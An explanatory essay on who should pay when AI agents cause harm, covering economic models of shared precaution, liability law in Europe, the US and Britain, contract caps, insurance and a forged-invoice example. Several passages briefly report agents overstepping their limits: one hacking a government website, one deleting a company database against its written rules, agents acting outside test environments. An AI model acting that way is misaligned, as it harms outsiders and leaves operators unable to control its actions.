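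### Two parties who can both prevent a harm

Suppose the builder spends x on care and the operator spends y. The chance of harm is p(x, y), which falls as either of them spends more, and the loss if it happens is H. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, takes the social goal to be the lowest total of spending on care and expected harm:

x + y + p(x, y)H

At the lowest total, the last euro the builder spends reduces expected harm by exactly one euro, and so does the last euro the operator spends. In symbols:

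−(∂p/∂x)H = 1 and −(∂p/∂y)H = 1

Here ∂p/∂x is the change in the chance of harm for each extra euro of the builder's care, and ∂p/∂y is the change for each extra euro of the operator's care. Spending beyond this point costs more than it saves, so the best outcome usually includes some accidents.

In the table, each side takes either full care or none, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Full care costs the builder €20 and the operator €10, and the loss is €1,000.

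| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | €0 | 10% | €100 | €100 |
| Builder only | €20 | 4% | €40 | €60 |
| Operator only | €10 | 6% | €60 | €70 |
| Both | €30 | 1% | €10 | €40 |

The numbers are invented, but the operator's check is about as effective as real checks. It prevents 40% of the harm on its own, and the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment fixed 39% of the hidden defects.

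Both should take care. But suppose the builder bears only 20% of any loss. If the operator is careful, the builder's expected cost is €12 without care (20% of €60) and €22 with care (€20 plus 20% of €10), so the builder takes no care. It would make the same choice if the operator were careless, because its expected cost would be €20 without care and €28 with care. The operator bears the other 80% and does take care, which lowers its own expected cost from €80 to €58. Their combined expected cost is €70, which is €30 more than if both took care.

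If the builder bears a share s of the loss, the operator bears 1 − s. When the operator is careful, the builder takes care if 20 + 10s is no more than 60s, so s must be at least 40%. When the builder is careful, the operator takes care if 10 + 10(1 − s) is no more than 40(1 − s), so the operator must bear at least a third of the loss and s can't exceed two thirds. Both sides therefore take care when the builder's share is between 40% and two thirds. Above two thirds, the operator stops taking care and the total rises to €60.

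Sometimes no division of the loss leads both sides to take care. If the builder's care cost €35 instead of €20, it would still be best for both to take care, at a total of €55. But the builder would take care only if it bore at least 70% of the loss, and the operator would stop taking care once the builder's share reached two thirds.

### Why a fixed share weakens care

In practice, care is usually a matter of degree. The builder can test on 100 forged invoices or 10,000, and the clerk can spend one minute on a payment or five. A builder that bears half the loss saves only half of the harm it prevents, so it stops spending on tests once another euro would prevent less than €2 of harm. It will skip a test that costs €1 and prevents €1.50 of harm, and the operator will skip similar checks.

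Splitting losses may raise the total cost of care and harm only modestly. Suppose the builder spends x euros on care, the operator spends y, and expected harm is 400/x + 400/y euros. The total is lowest, at €80, when each side spends €20. If they split losses equally, each spends about €14 and the total is about €85. If the builder bears 20% of losses and the operator 80%, the total is about €94. An even split is therefore tolerable, and better than a lopsided one, when both sides' care matters about equally.

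Holmström proved a general version of this result in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982). In his model, the members of a team share what they produce, and nobody can see how hard each one works. In the economist Rasmusen's summary, no contract that divides the entire output among the members can get them all to make the efficient effort. Border gives a short argument for this in *Moral hazard in teams*. To make the efficient effort, each member would have to receive the whole of each extra euro the team earns, but the members' shares of that euro can add up to only one euro. Border warns that this argument covers only smooth sharing rules, and that rules with sudden jumps need a longer proof.

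The builder and the operator would each have the right incentive to take care only if each bore the full €1,000 loss, or €2,000 between them. Shavell notes that this is possible if the injurer pays the state and the victim bears its own loss. The wholesaler would then get nothing from the builder, so it would have little reason to report the harm, and the builder might well pay it to keep quiet.

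### Judging what each side did

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) restates Holmström's result and lists monitoring and penalties among the ways around it. A negligence rule uses both. If a court decides that a careful builder would have spent the €20, a builder that didn't spend it must pay for the whole loss. The operator bears the whole loss if the builder did spend it.

If the operator is careful, the builder now compares €20 for care with €60 in expected payments, and takes care. The operator knows it will bear the remaining losses. It compares €20 if it takes care (€10 for the care plus €10 in expected harm) with €40 if it doesn't, so it takes care too. The rule still works if the builder's care costs €35, a case in which no fixed share worked. Shavell credits the general proof to Brown (1973). The second party in that proof is the victim, and the wholesaler fits that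 role because it either loses its own money or has to pay the supplier first.

The rule avoids Holmström's problem because payment depends on what the builder did as well as on the size of the loss. The court therefore has to know how much care was enough, which requires knowing how p(x, y) varies with x and y, and hardly anyone knows this for an AI agent. A court also can't penalise carelessness it can't observe, so a builder might test thoroughly, because tests leave records, but choose training examples carelessly. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) adds that if courts make mistakes, firms may spend too much on care to protect themselves from a wrong verdict.

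The court could instead judge only the operator. The builder would pay for every loss unless the operator had been careless, in which case the operator would pay. In the table, the operator would spend €10 to avoid an expected €40, and the builder would spend €20 to cut its expected payments from €60 to €10, so both would take care again. A court can establish whether a clerk rang a supplier much more easily than whether a company trained a model well enough, which is a good reason to prefer this version for agents. But an operator that has done the required checks has no reason to limit how much it uses the agent, since the builder pays for whatever still goes wrong.

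### When a party can't pay, can't see or can change the price

All these rules depend on the builder having enough money to pay for the losses. Suppose it is a start-up with only €300. Under the negligence rule, skipping care costs it an expected €18 (6% of €300), which is less than the €20 cost of care, so it takes the risk. Shavell's possible remedies include requiring minimum assets, regulating safety, and holding another firm liable if it has some control over the builder. Britain's proposed financial test for self-driving companies is one such remedy.

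A party that can't see what the other is doing has to guess. Suppose the operator bears 30% of the loss and believes the builder has been careful. Checking would cost it €13 in total and not checking €12, so it doesn't check. If the builder's testing was in fact worthless, the chance of harm is 10%, and the operator should have checked. Between 40% and two thirds, each side does best by taking care whatever the other does. A division well inside that range is safer because it doesn't depend on either side trusting the other.

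Even when the operator bears every loss, the agent's price can give the builder some of the incentive to take care that liability would. Suppose the builder's care costs €20 and saves a careful operator €50 in expected harm. The operator would pay up to €50 more for a carefully built agent, so any extra charge between €20 and €50 leaves both better off. Shavell points out that customers who know a product's risks perfectly will pay less for a risky one, which gives the seller the right incentive without any liability. But if buyers can't tell the difference, a careless builder can charge the higher price too, and Staufer and colleagues found little public information about safety to help buyers judge.

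Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that in some conditions the division of liability doesn't affect care. In this model, one model provider serves several competing firms. If a regulator moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider charges them more and everyone takes as much care as before. This is consistent with Holmström because Tsoy lets the provider and each firm bargain over the firm's safety spending as well as the fee. Two large companies with lawyers and auditors might be able to bargain over both. The wholesaler just accepts standard terms, so the division of losses probably matters more in its case.

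### How a weak safety rule can backfire

A regulator can also require a minimum level of safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that setting a low minimum for only one party can make the final product less safe.

In the basic model, a "generalist" makes a general-purpose AI model and a "specialist" adapts it for a particular use. The generalist first raises safety to some level, then the specialist can add to it. Each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies agree how to split the revenue before either invests.

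Suppose the builder and operator split the revenue equally, and the cost and revenue figures are all 1. Without regulation, each adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.50. This is half the level that would maximise their joint profit, because each gets only half the revenue its own work brings in. Holmström found the same weakness.

Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of 0.49, just below the 0.50 it already reaches. This lets the generalist stop investing altogether, because the specialist can still make a small profit by reaching 0.49 alone. The generalist's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005, and safety falls to 0.49.

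That drop is small, but with the same equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum, so the product can lose up to a quarter of its safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum lowers safety however the two companies split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. In their worked example, the companies renegotiate the split after the rule is announced, and safety still falls to 0.49.

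A minimum at or above the unregulated level can't backfire, and minimums for both companies can help both. If the generalist has to reach 0.50 and the specialist 1.00, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each would have gained if both had agreed to do more, but neither could trust the other to keep the agreement without a binding rule.

Tsoy's model also includes minimum standards, but they don't backfire. A minimum below what the firms would do anyway changes nothing, and a higher one increases safety, though a very strict one might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues simplifying costs and not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The order of events probably matters too. Tsoy's provider invests before it negotiates its fees, so it gets less if it has neglected safety, whereas Laufer and colleagues'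 generalist secures its share before it invests. If so, operators could protect themselves by testing an agent before agreeing a price.

Even without backfiring, Tsoy's provider may invest too little, because it receives in fees only part of what its care is worth to the firms. Operators can also take too little care. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models many deployers whose checks produce tools and knowledge that benefit everyone. Each deployer pays the full cost of its own checks but bears only a fraction of the harm if they fail. The amount of checking approaches zero as that fraction does.

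None of these models is based on data from real companies. Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a quantity that either company can supply, so their specialist can make up for the generalist. A wholesaler can't make up for poor training in the same way by checking more invoices. Their specialist is also closer to an agent builder than to a business that just uses the product. Tsoy assumes similar firms, perfect enforcement and small errors rather than catastrophes. The backfiring result still gives regulators good reason to be wary of setting an easy standard for the company closest to the customer and none for the model maker.

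### The cheapest cost avoider

A simpler approach is to put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. Lawyers and economists call this party the "cheapest cost avoider" or "least-cost avoider". Shavell traces the idea to Guido Calabresi's work in 1970. A court only has to compare what it would have cost each side to prevent the loss, not calculate the ideal amount of care from both.

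Shavell explains that the principle assumes either party could prevent the accident alone, but in the table neither can. The total is €40 if both take care and €60 if the builder bears the whole loss. If the operator bears the whole loss and doesn't pay extra for a careful agent, the builder has no reason to take care and the total is €70, even though the operator looks like the cheapest avoider because its care costs half as much and prevents more harm per euro. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) accepts the principle but warns that where several parties can reduce a harm, any party not exposed to the loss will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

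The principle works better when applied to one failure at a time, because many failures do have one party that can prevent them cheaply.

| Failure | Probable cheapest avoider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model believes false claims in documents | Model maker | Better training helps every product that uses the model |
| The agent pays a changed bank account immediately | Agent builder | It can build a hold once for all its customers |
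| The supplier list contains an old account number | Operator | It knows its suppliers and can ring them |
| A former employee can still start the agent | Operator | It knows who has left |

The answer can change with the number of customers. If a hold costs the builder €100,000 and the builder has 2,000 customers, that is €50 per customer, far less than the €2,500 a year each customer might spend on extra checks by a clerk. With ten customers, the hold costs €10,000 per customer, as much as four years of those checks.

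*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) argues that developers should bear more of the liability as models become more autonomous, because operators can do less to reduce harm and developers know more than their customers. This is convincing for mistakes inside the model but less convincing for permissions, since the operator can cap a very autonomous agent's spending as easily as a simple one's.

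Preventing some failures takes care from both the builder and the operator. A hold on payments to changed accounts is useless if the operator's clerk releases every payment without ringing the supplier, and the clerk can't ring in time if the agent never holds the payment. Naming either side as the cheapest avoider would leave the other free to neglect its part.

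## Who pays when both sides contributed to the harm

The supplier can claim its money from the wholesaler, the only one it has dealt with, without first working out whether the wholesaler or the builder was more careless. The wholesaler must then try to recover some of the cost from the builder.

### The claim against the operator

The supplier's claim is simple because it is for a debt. The wholesaler received the goods and hasn't paid for them, and sending €40,000 to a fraudster normally doesn't settle the bill. It makes no difference whether a clerk or an agent sent the money, or whether either was careless.

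In November 2022, Air Canada's website chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. Moffatt relied on this, but Air Canada refused the refund because another page on its site ruled out claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

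The decision doesn't bind other courts, but few of them seem likely to accept Air Canada's argument. Moffatt also never had to find out who built the chatbot.

An outsider who has no contract with the operator and didn't rely on anything it said has a harder case. Under the law of agency, which covers people who act on behalf of others, an employer pays for an employee's negligence at work even if the employer chose and supervised that employee carefully. An AI agent isn't an agent in this sense. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. If the wholesaler's agent deletes a stranger's files, the stranger would therefore usually have to prove that the wholesaler was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the agent. A careful wholesaler might owe nothing, even if its agent made a serious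 error.

Contract law is stricter with operators. Nearly all American states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets "electronic agents" make binding contracts that no human has reviewed. An AI purchasing agent could therefore commit the wholesaler to buying 5,000 pallets by mistake, though a seller who could see the mistake might not be able to enforce the contract.

Agency law can also make the builder liable. Derek Mobley, who says more than 100 employers rejected him, sued Workday, the supplier of their screening software, for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. The court hasn't found that Workday discriminated. But if the theory holds, applicants rejected by the wholesaler's recruitment agent could sue its builder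 directly.

### Product liability in Europe

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) will, for some harms, let the outsider claim against the builder without having to prove carelessness. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026 and counts software as a product, including AI that customers use online. Software that someone develops and shares free of charge, outside any business, is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial agent is liable for the result.

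Suppose a home-care company uses an agent to schedule its nurses. The agent cancels a diabetic patient's visits, and the patient ends up in hospital. The agent builder is liable if the patient shows that the agent was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the injury. If the model caused the defect, the model maker may be liable too, because the directive covers makers of defective components, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

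The patient can't inspect the agent, so the directive makes proof easier. Once the patient has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the builder to disclose relevant evidence, and if the builder refuses, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the agent obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the patient only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The builder can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

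Makers of traditional products can often escape liability by showing that the defect appeared after the product left their control. A builder that can still update its agent mostly loses this defence. It remains liable for defects that its updates introduce, and for failing to supply updates needed to keep the agent safe. If the builder replaces the model and the new one starts cancelling visits, the builder can't defend itself by showing that the agent worked well when the care company bought it.

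An operator that substantially modifies an agent outside the builder's control and then puts it into service takes on the manufacturer's liability. It can similarly become the provider under Article 25 of the AI Act. Adjusting ordinary settings that the builder expected customers to change probably doesn't count as a substantial modification.

If the care company was also careless, for example by ignoring a warning about the missed visits, that doesn't reduce what the builder owes the patient. When several companies are liable for the same injury, the patient can collect the full amount from any of them, and the one that pays can then seek contributions from the others. The builder also can't limit its liability to the patient by contract.

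Under the directive, only people can claim, not companies, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and data used professionally. Purely financial losses, breaches of privacy and discrimination aren't grounds for a claim by themselves.

The directive therefore doesn't compensate the wholesaler, its supplier, or applicants whom the recruitment agent unfairly rejected. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) gives a similar example of an agent that wrongly merges two customer records and erases one customer's history. The directive doesn't cover the company's loss, because the company used the data for work.

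People whose losses are excluded have to rely on national law, which usually means proving fault or a breach of contract. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made fault easier to prove, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### Product liability in the United States

American courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let Megan Garcia bring product liability claims against Character Technologies, the maker of a chatbot app, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. She also allowed a claim that Google was liable for supplying a component. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

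A similar argument should be easier to make about an agent, because deleting a file or sending a payment looks less like expression than a conversation does. But American product liability law generally covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself, so a business that has only lost money usually has to sue under its contract.

Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as AB 316 and in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

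California's AB 316 stops the builder and the operator from both blaming the software and leaving the injured outsider with nobody to sue. The law is narrow because it leaves other defences alone. A builder can still argue that its agent didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that the operator was more at fault. The law also doesn't make anyone liable who otherwise wouldn't be. TechNet, an industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, while the state's labour federation supported it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

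A builder might also argue that it met its duty by warning the operator, as drug makers do by warning doctors. This argument would be weak if the builder knew that its typical customer was a small firm with no one qualified to act on the warning.

### Washington's turn to lawsuits

The federal government has begun to present lawsuits as an alternative to new safety rules. In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But the administration wants to rely mainly on existing law, under which it is often unclear whether the builder or the business using the agent has to pay.

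Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), argued instead that "the man who wielded the hammer" should face the consequences. He was speaking at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, in response to a question about OpenAI's disclosure that one of its agents had hacked an Australian government website. Ferguson rejected the idea that agents "have wills and desires of their own", and said that in many such cases the audit trails show that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". Bolt (2026) quotes his remarks at length in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*.

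Comparing an agent to a hammer works if someone tells the agent to hack a website and it does. The comparison is less helpful when one company builds the agent, another gives it access to a bank account, and an employee asks it to clear a backlog. Ferguson's account of the audit trails also doesn't fit every case. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database broke its written rules, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, but it used only access that someone had left available to it.

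Ferguson's record suggests more sympathy for builders than the hammer remark might. In 2024, as a commissioner, Ferguson opposed the FTC's case against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. The FTC dropped its order against Rytr in December 2025. By Brinsa's account, Ferguson thought the maker of a tool with lawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will break the law with it. On that view, the builder of the invoice agent would face little risk of liability unless it had misled its customers or ignored a danger it knew about.

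The remarks aren't a rule, but the FTC is also investigating. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that the inquiry covers OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR, and concerns safety controls, consumer data and agents that acted outside their test environments. Such an investigation could force companies to change their practices without compensating anyone they had already harmed.

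Existing law is particularly weak when an agent hacks someone, because the main federal hacking statute applies to people who access a computer intentionally. If an agent breaks into a hospital's system while doing an innocent task, its builder and its operator may both lack that intention. Stanciuc reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that existing law might hold nobody liable for an agent's conduct even when the same conduct by a person would have been a crime.

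Two proposals in Congress would handle this differently. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, want to make both operators and developers civilly and criminally liable for hacking by agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Stanciuc describes the developers' part as liability for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, so a developer that took proper care could escape it. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. The bill aims to make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

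Hawley's position conflicts with that of the White House and much of the Republican Party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). This conflict makes the senators' bill hard to pass. The bill is also about hacking, so it wouldn't help a company whose agent had paid a forged invoice.

### How a jury divided the blame for a Tesla crash

In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a jury had to divide fault between the maker of an automated system and the person supervising it. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the Autopilot driver-assistance system on. McGee dropped a phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

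Tesla said the driver, McGee, was entirely to blame. He had looked away from the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. The victims' lawyers argued that Tesla had let Autopilot work on roads it wasn't designed for, hadn't done enough to keep drivers attentive, and had encouraged people to trust the system too much.

In August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than cover the victims' losses. Tesla's total was about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. Tesla had said it would appeal.

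McGee had settled with the victims before the trial. Florida generally makes each defendant pay only its own share of the compensation, so the victims couldn't collect McGee's 67%, about $86 million, from Tesla, and very few drivers could pay that much themselves. Under the European directive's rule, Tesla would have had to pay the full $129 million and then try to recover McGee's share. For an injured outsider, that rule can matter more than whether the jury assigns the builder a third of the blame or half.

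The jury found the builder partly responsible even though the supervisor had made an obvious mistake, and much of the case against Tesla was that it had failed to plan for such mistakes. An agent builder that tells customers to review every payment, while advertising that nobody needs to, would be open to a similar argument. But this was one jury in a case about a death, and punitive damages make up more than four fifths of what Tesla owes, so a dispute between two businesses over €40,000 is unlikely to go the same way.

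### Three views of who should pay

Supporters of strict liability would make the builder pay for harm its agent causes even if the builder took reasonable care. They argue that the builder knows the product best and can spread the cost across its customers through the price. An injured person can't easily prove that a company chose its training data carelessly, especially while nobody agrees on what careful training looks like. And a builder that must also pay for accidents that reasonable care wouldn't prevent has a reason not to release an agent that is dangerous despite the builder's best efforts.

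The drawback is that the builder would also pay for mistakes it couldn't prevent, such as an operator giving an agent a password to all its systems. The builder could refuse reckless customers or charge them more, but only if it can tell who they are. A small builder might go bankrupt after one large claim, leaving later victims with nothing.

Under a fault-based rule, each company would pay only if it had been careless. This rewards a builder for testing thoroughly, and it doesn't punish a company for selling a useful product that someone else misuses. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers. He said negligence law can still push firms towards better testing, as it has in computer security.

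Dividing payment by fault is difficult when fault is hard to prove. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Axios that courts don't always need to look inside the system, because they can infer fault when a self-driving car runs a red light. That kind of inference works for a patient whose nurse never came, but less well for a job applicant whom a recruitment agent ranked 80th, because the ranking might have been right.

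Under an operator-first rule, the business using the agent pays the outsider and then recovers what it can from the builder. The outsider usually knows which business it dealt with, even if it has never heard of the software. The operator chose the agent, profits from it and, unlike the outsider, has a contract with the builder. Britain's consumer regulator takes this approach, and employers have long been liable for their staff on similar grounds.

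Having the operator pay the outsider first seems the best starting point for most losses that business agents cause, because the outsider then doesn't have to argue about software. This is fair to the operator only if the operator can recover the builder's share. Without that recovery, the builder has too little reason to take care, as the model of the two sides' precautions predicts. For serious injuries, the outsider should also be able to sue the builder directly, since a small operator may not have enough money.

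### How contracts shift the cost back

In practice, the operator often can't recover much. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (June 2025) exclude indirect losses and limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. OpenAI's business terms have also used a 12-month fee limit. If the wholesaler pays its agent builder €6,000 a year on similar terms, it can recover at most €6,000 of the €40,000.

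The agent builder has the same problem with the model maker. Suppose it pays the model maker €1 million a year and has 2,000 customers. If a faulty model update costs each customer €40,000, their losses come to €80 million, but the model maker owes the agent builder no more than €1 million.

Large AI companies promise to cover some claims, mostly about copyright and other intellectual property. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment, for example, protects business customers who are sued over the output of its Copilot products, provided they use the required safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI make similar promises to business customers, but none of these promises covers a payment to the wrong bank account.

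The terms also make the customer responsible for much of the checking. Anthropic's terms make the customer responsible for judging whether an output suits its purpose, including "where human review is appropriate". OpenAI's *Usage Policies* (October 2025) forbid automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment and financial activities, "without human review". An agent that pays invoices of up to €50,000 without human approval may well break that rule. The model maker could then say that the agent builder had broken its terms. If the agent builder's contract with the wholesaler repeats the rule, the builder could say the same of the wholesaler.

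A builder that charges €6,000 a year can reasonably argue for a cap on its liability. It can't insure every customer against unlimited losses, and without a cap its prices would rise for everyone, including customers who only use the agent to file receipts. But a cap tied to fees doesn't reflect how much harm an agent can do. A fairer cap might rise with the authority the builder invites customers to give the agent, so that a builder advertising automatic payments of up to €50,000 would accept liability for at least one payment of that size.

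### What insurers cover

The wholesaler's insurance may not cover the rest. Ordinary business liability policies mostly cover injuries and property damage, and until recently many didn't mention AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers don't have to add these exclusions, so two similar companies may have very different cover.

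A crime policy is more relevant to a forged invoice, because many cover money that a fraudster tricks a company into sending. But some describe the loss as one where a criminal deceives an employee, and an agent isn't an employee. Many also require someone to confirm changed bank details by telephone. The wholesaler had bought the agent to avoid making such calls, and the insurer could refuse to pay because nobody rang the supplier.

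Some insurers now sell cover designed for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that can pay legal costs and damages if an AI system performs much worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, tests agents against its own safety standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. This gives builders a reason to accept outside testing, though an insurer that profits from selling policies may be tempted to set an easy test.

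Insurers worry most about many customers making claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 operators, each with a 1% chance a year of losing €40,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about €4 million a year. If all 10,000 use the same model and one bad update makes it accept forged invoices, the insurer owes €400 million in a week, equal to 100 years of expected claims.

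### Britain's rule that the insurer pays first

Britain has decided that people hurt by a self-driving car shouldn't have to wait while companies argue about fault. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove a defect or anyone's negligence. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. It may also be able to recover from an owner who knew about a safety-critical update and failed to install it. If the victim was partly to blame, the insurer pays correspondingly less. The rule is untested because Britain hasn't authorised any self-driving cars yet.

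British banks already split the cost of some fraud in a similar way. Since October 2024, a bank has generally had to refund a consumer, small charity or very small business tricked into sending money to a fraudster within the UK, up to £85,000. A wholesaler with 200 staff is too large to qualify. The sender's bank pays the customer and then collects half from the recipient's bank. An even split is crude, but it saves the two banks from investigating every case.

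The insurer-first rule would be difficult to extend to all AI agents. Every car on the road must have insurance and a number plate, whereas nobody keeps a list of agents. Motor insurers also have decades of accident data and mostly deal with crashes that happen one at a time. An agent can cause almost any kind of loss, including a lost sale or a damaged reputation, so a premium that covers every kind would be hard to set.

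Requiring operators to carry insurance could work for a narrow group of agents, such as those that can make payments without human approval. Banks could refuse to give an agent payment access unless its operator showed proof of insurance. The insurer would pay outsiders up to a fixed sum, but not the operator, who would otherwise have less reason to be careful. Governments might also have to cover losses above a certain total, in case one model failed everywhere at once.

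Under the British rule, the manufacturer owes the insurer whatever it would have owed the victim, so a cap in the car owner's contract doesn't protect the manufacturer. This feature is also worth copying for agents, but it would get around the 12-month caps only if the outsider had a claim against the builder. Outsiders often have no such claim for purely financial losses, so lawmakers would have to create one.

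### The forged invoice in Germany and California

If the wholesaler is in Germany, it probably has to pay the supplier the €40,000 again. In a 2023 case between two companies, the higher regional court in Karlsruhe ordered the buyer of a used car to pay the €13,500 price a second time after it had followed the payment instructions in a forged email. The new product liability directive doesn't help, because both parties are companies and the loss is purely financial.

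The wholesaler might recover the money from its bank. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the recipient's name with the account number before sending a transfer. The bank must refund the payment if it failed to make a required check and the money went to the wrong person as a result. But if it warned of a mismatch and the agent went ahead, the wholesaler normally bears the loss. Businesses that send payments in batches, as the wholesaler's agent does, may also opt out of the check for those payments.

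The wholesaler could then sue the builder for breach of contract. Suppose a court decides that the builder was 60% to blame, because its agent paid a changed account immediately, and the wholesaler 40%, because a manager had told the agent not to hold up invoices. The builder's share is €24,000, but its standard terms limit it to €6,000. German courts often refuse to enforce such limits, even between businesses, if the company relying on them broke a central duty of the contract and the limit doesn't cover the kind of loss it could foresee. Paying the right people is a central duty of a payment agent, so the wholesaler has a good chance of getting the €24,000. It could lose that chance if another country's law governs the contract.

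If the same wholesaler were in California, it would probably still owe the supplier, though it could dispute this if a hacker had got into the supplier's own mailbox. In *Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* (2018), one dealer bought 20 cars from another but paid a fraudster for them. A federal appeals court told the trial court to consider how far each dealer's carelessness had contributed to the loss. A Californian court wouldn't have to follow that decision, because the case arose elsewhere.

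The Californian bank can usually rely on the account number alone, unless it actually knows that the name doesn't match. AB 316 stops the builder from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but the builder doesn't need that argument because the contract caps its liability. California generally enforces such caps between businesses unless the protected company committed fraud or caused harm deliberately. The wholesaler also can't easily avoid the contract by suing for negligence, because its loss is purely financial.

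| | Germany | California |
|---|---|---|
| Does the wholesaler still owe the supplier? | Probably | Probably, unless the supplier's carelessness contributed |
| Must the bank compare the name with the account number? | Yes, unless the wholesaler opted out for batches | No |
| Does strict product liability apply? | No | No |
| Likely payment from the builder if it broke the contract | €24,000 if the court rejects the cap, otherwise €6,000 | Up to €6,000 |
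| Loss left with the wholesaler, without insurance or a refund | €16,000 or €34,000 | At least €34,000 |

The €18,000 difference between the two German outcomes depends on a rule about standard contract terms that is much older than AI agents. A lawsuit over €24,000 is expensive enough that the wholesaler might accept the builder's offer of €6,000 in either place.
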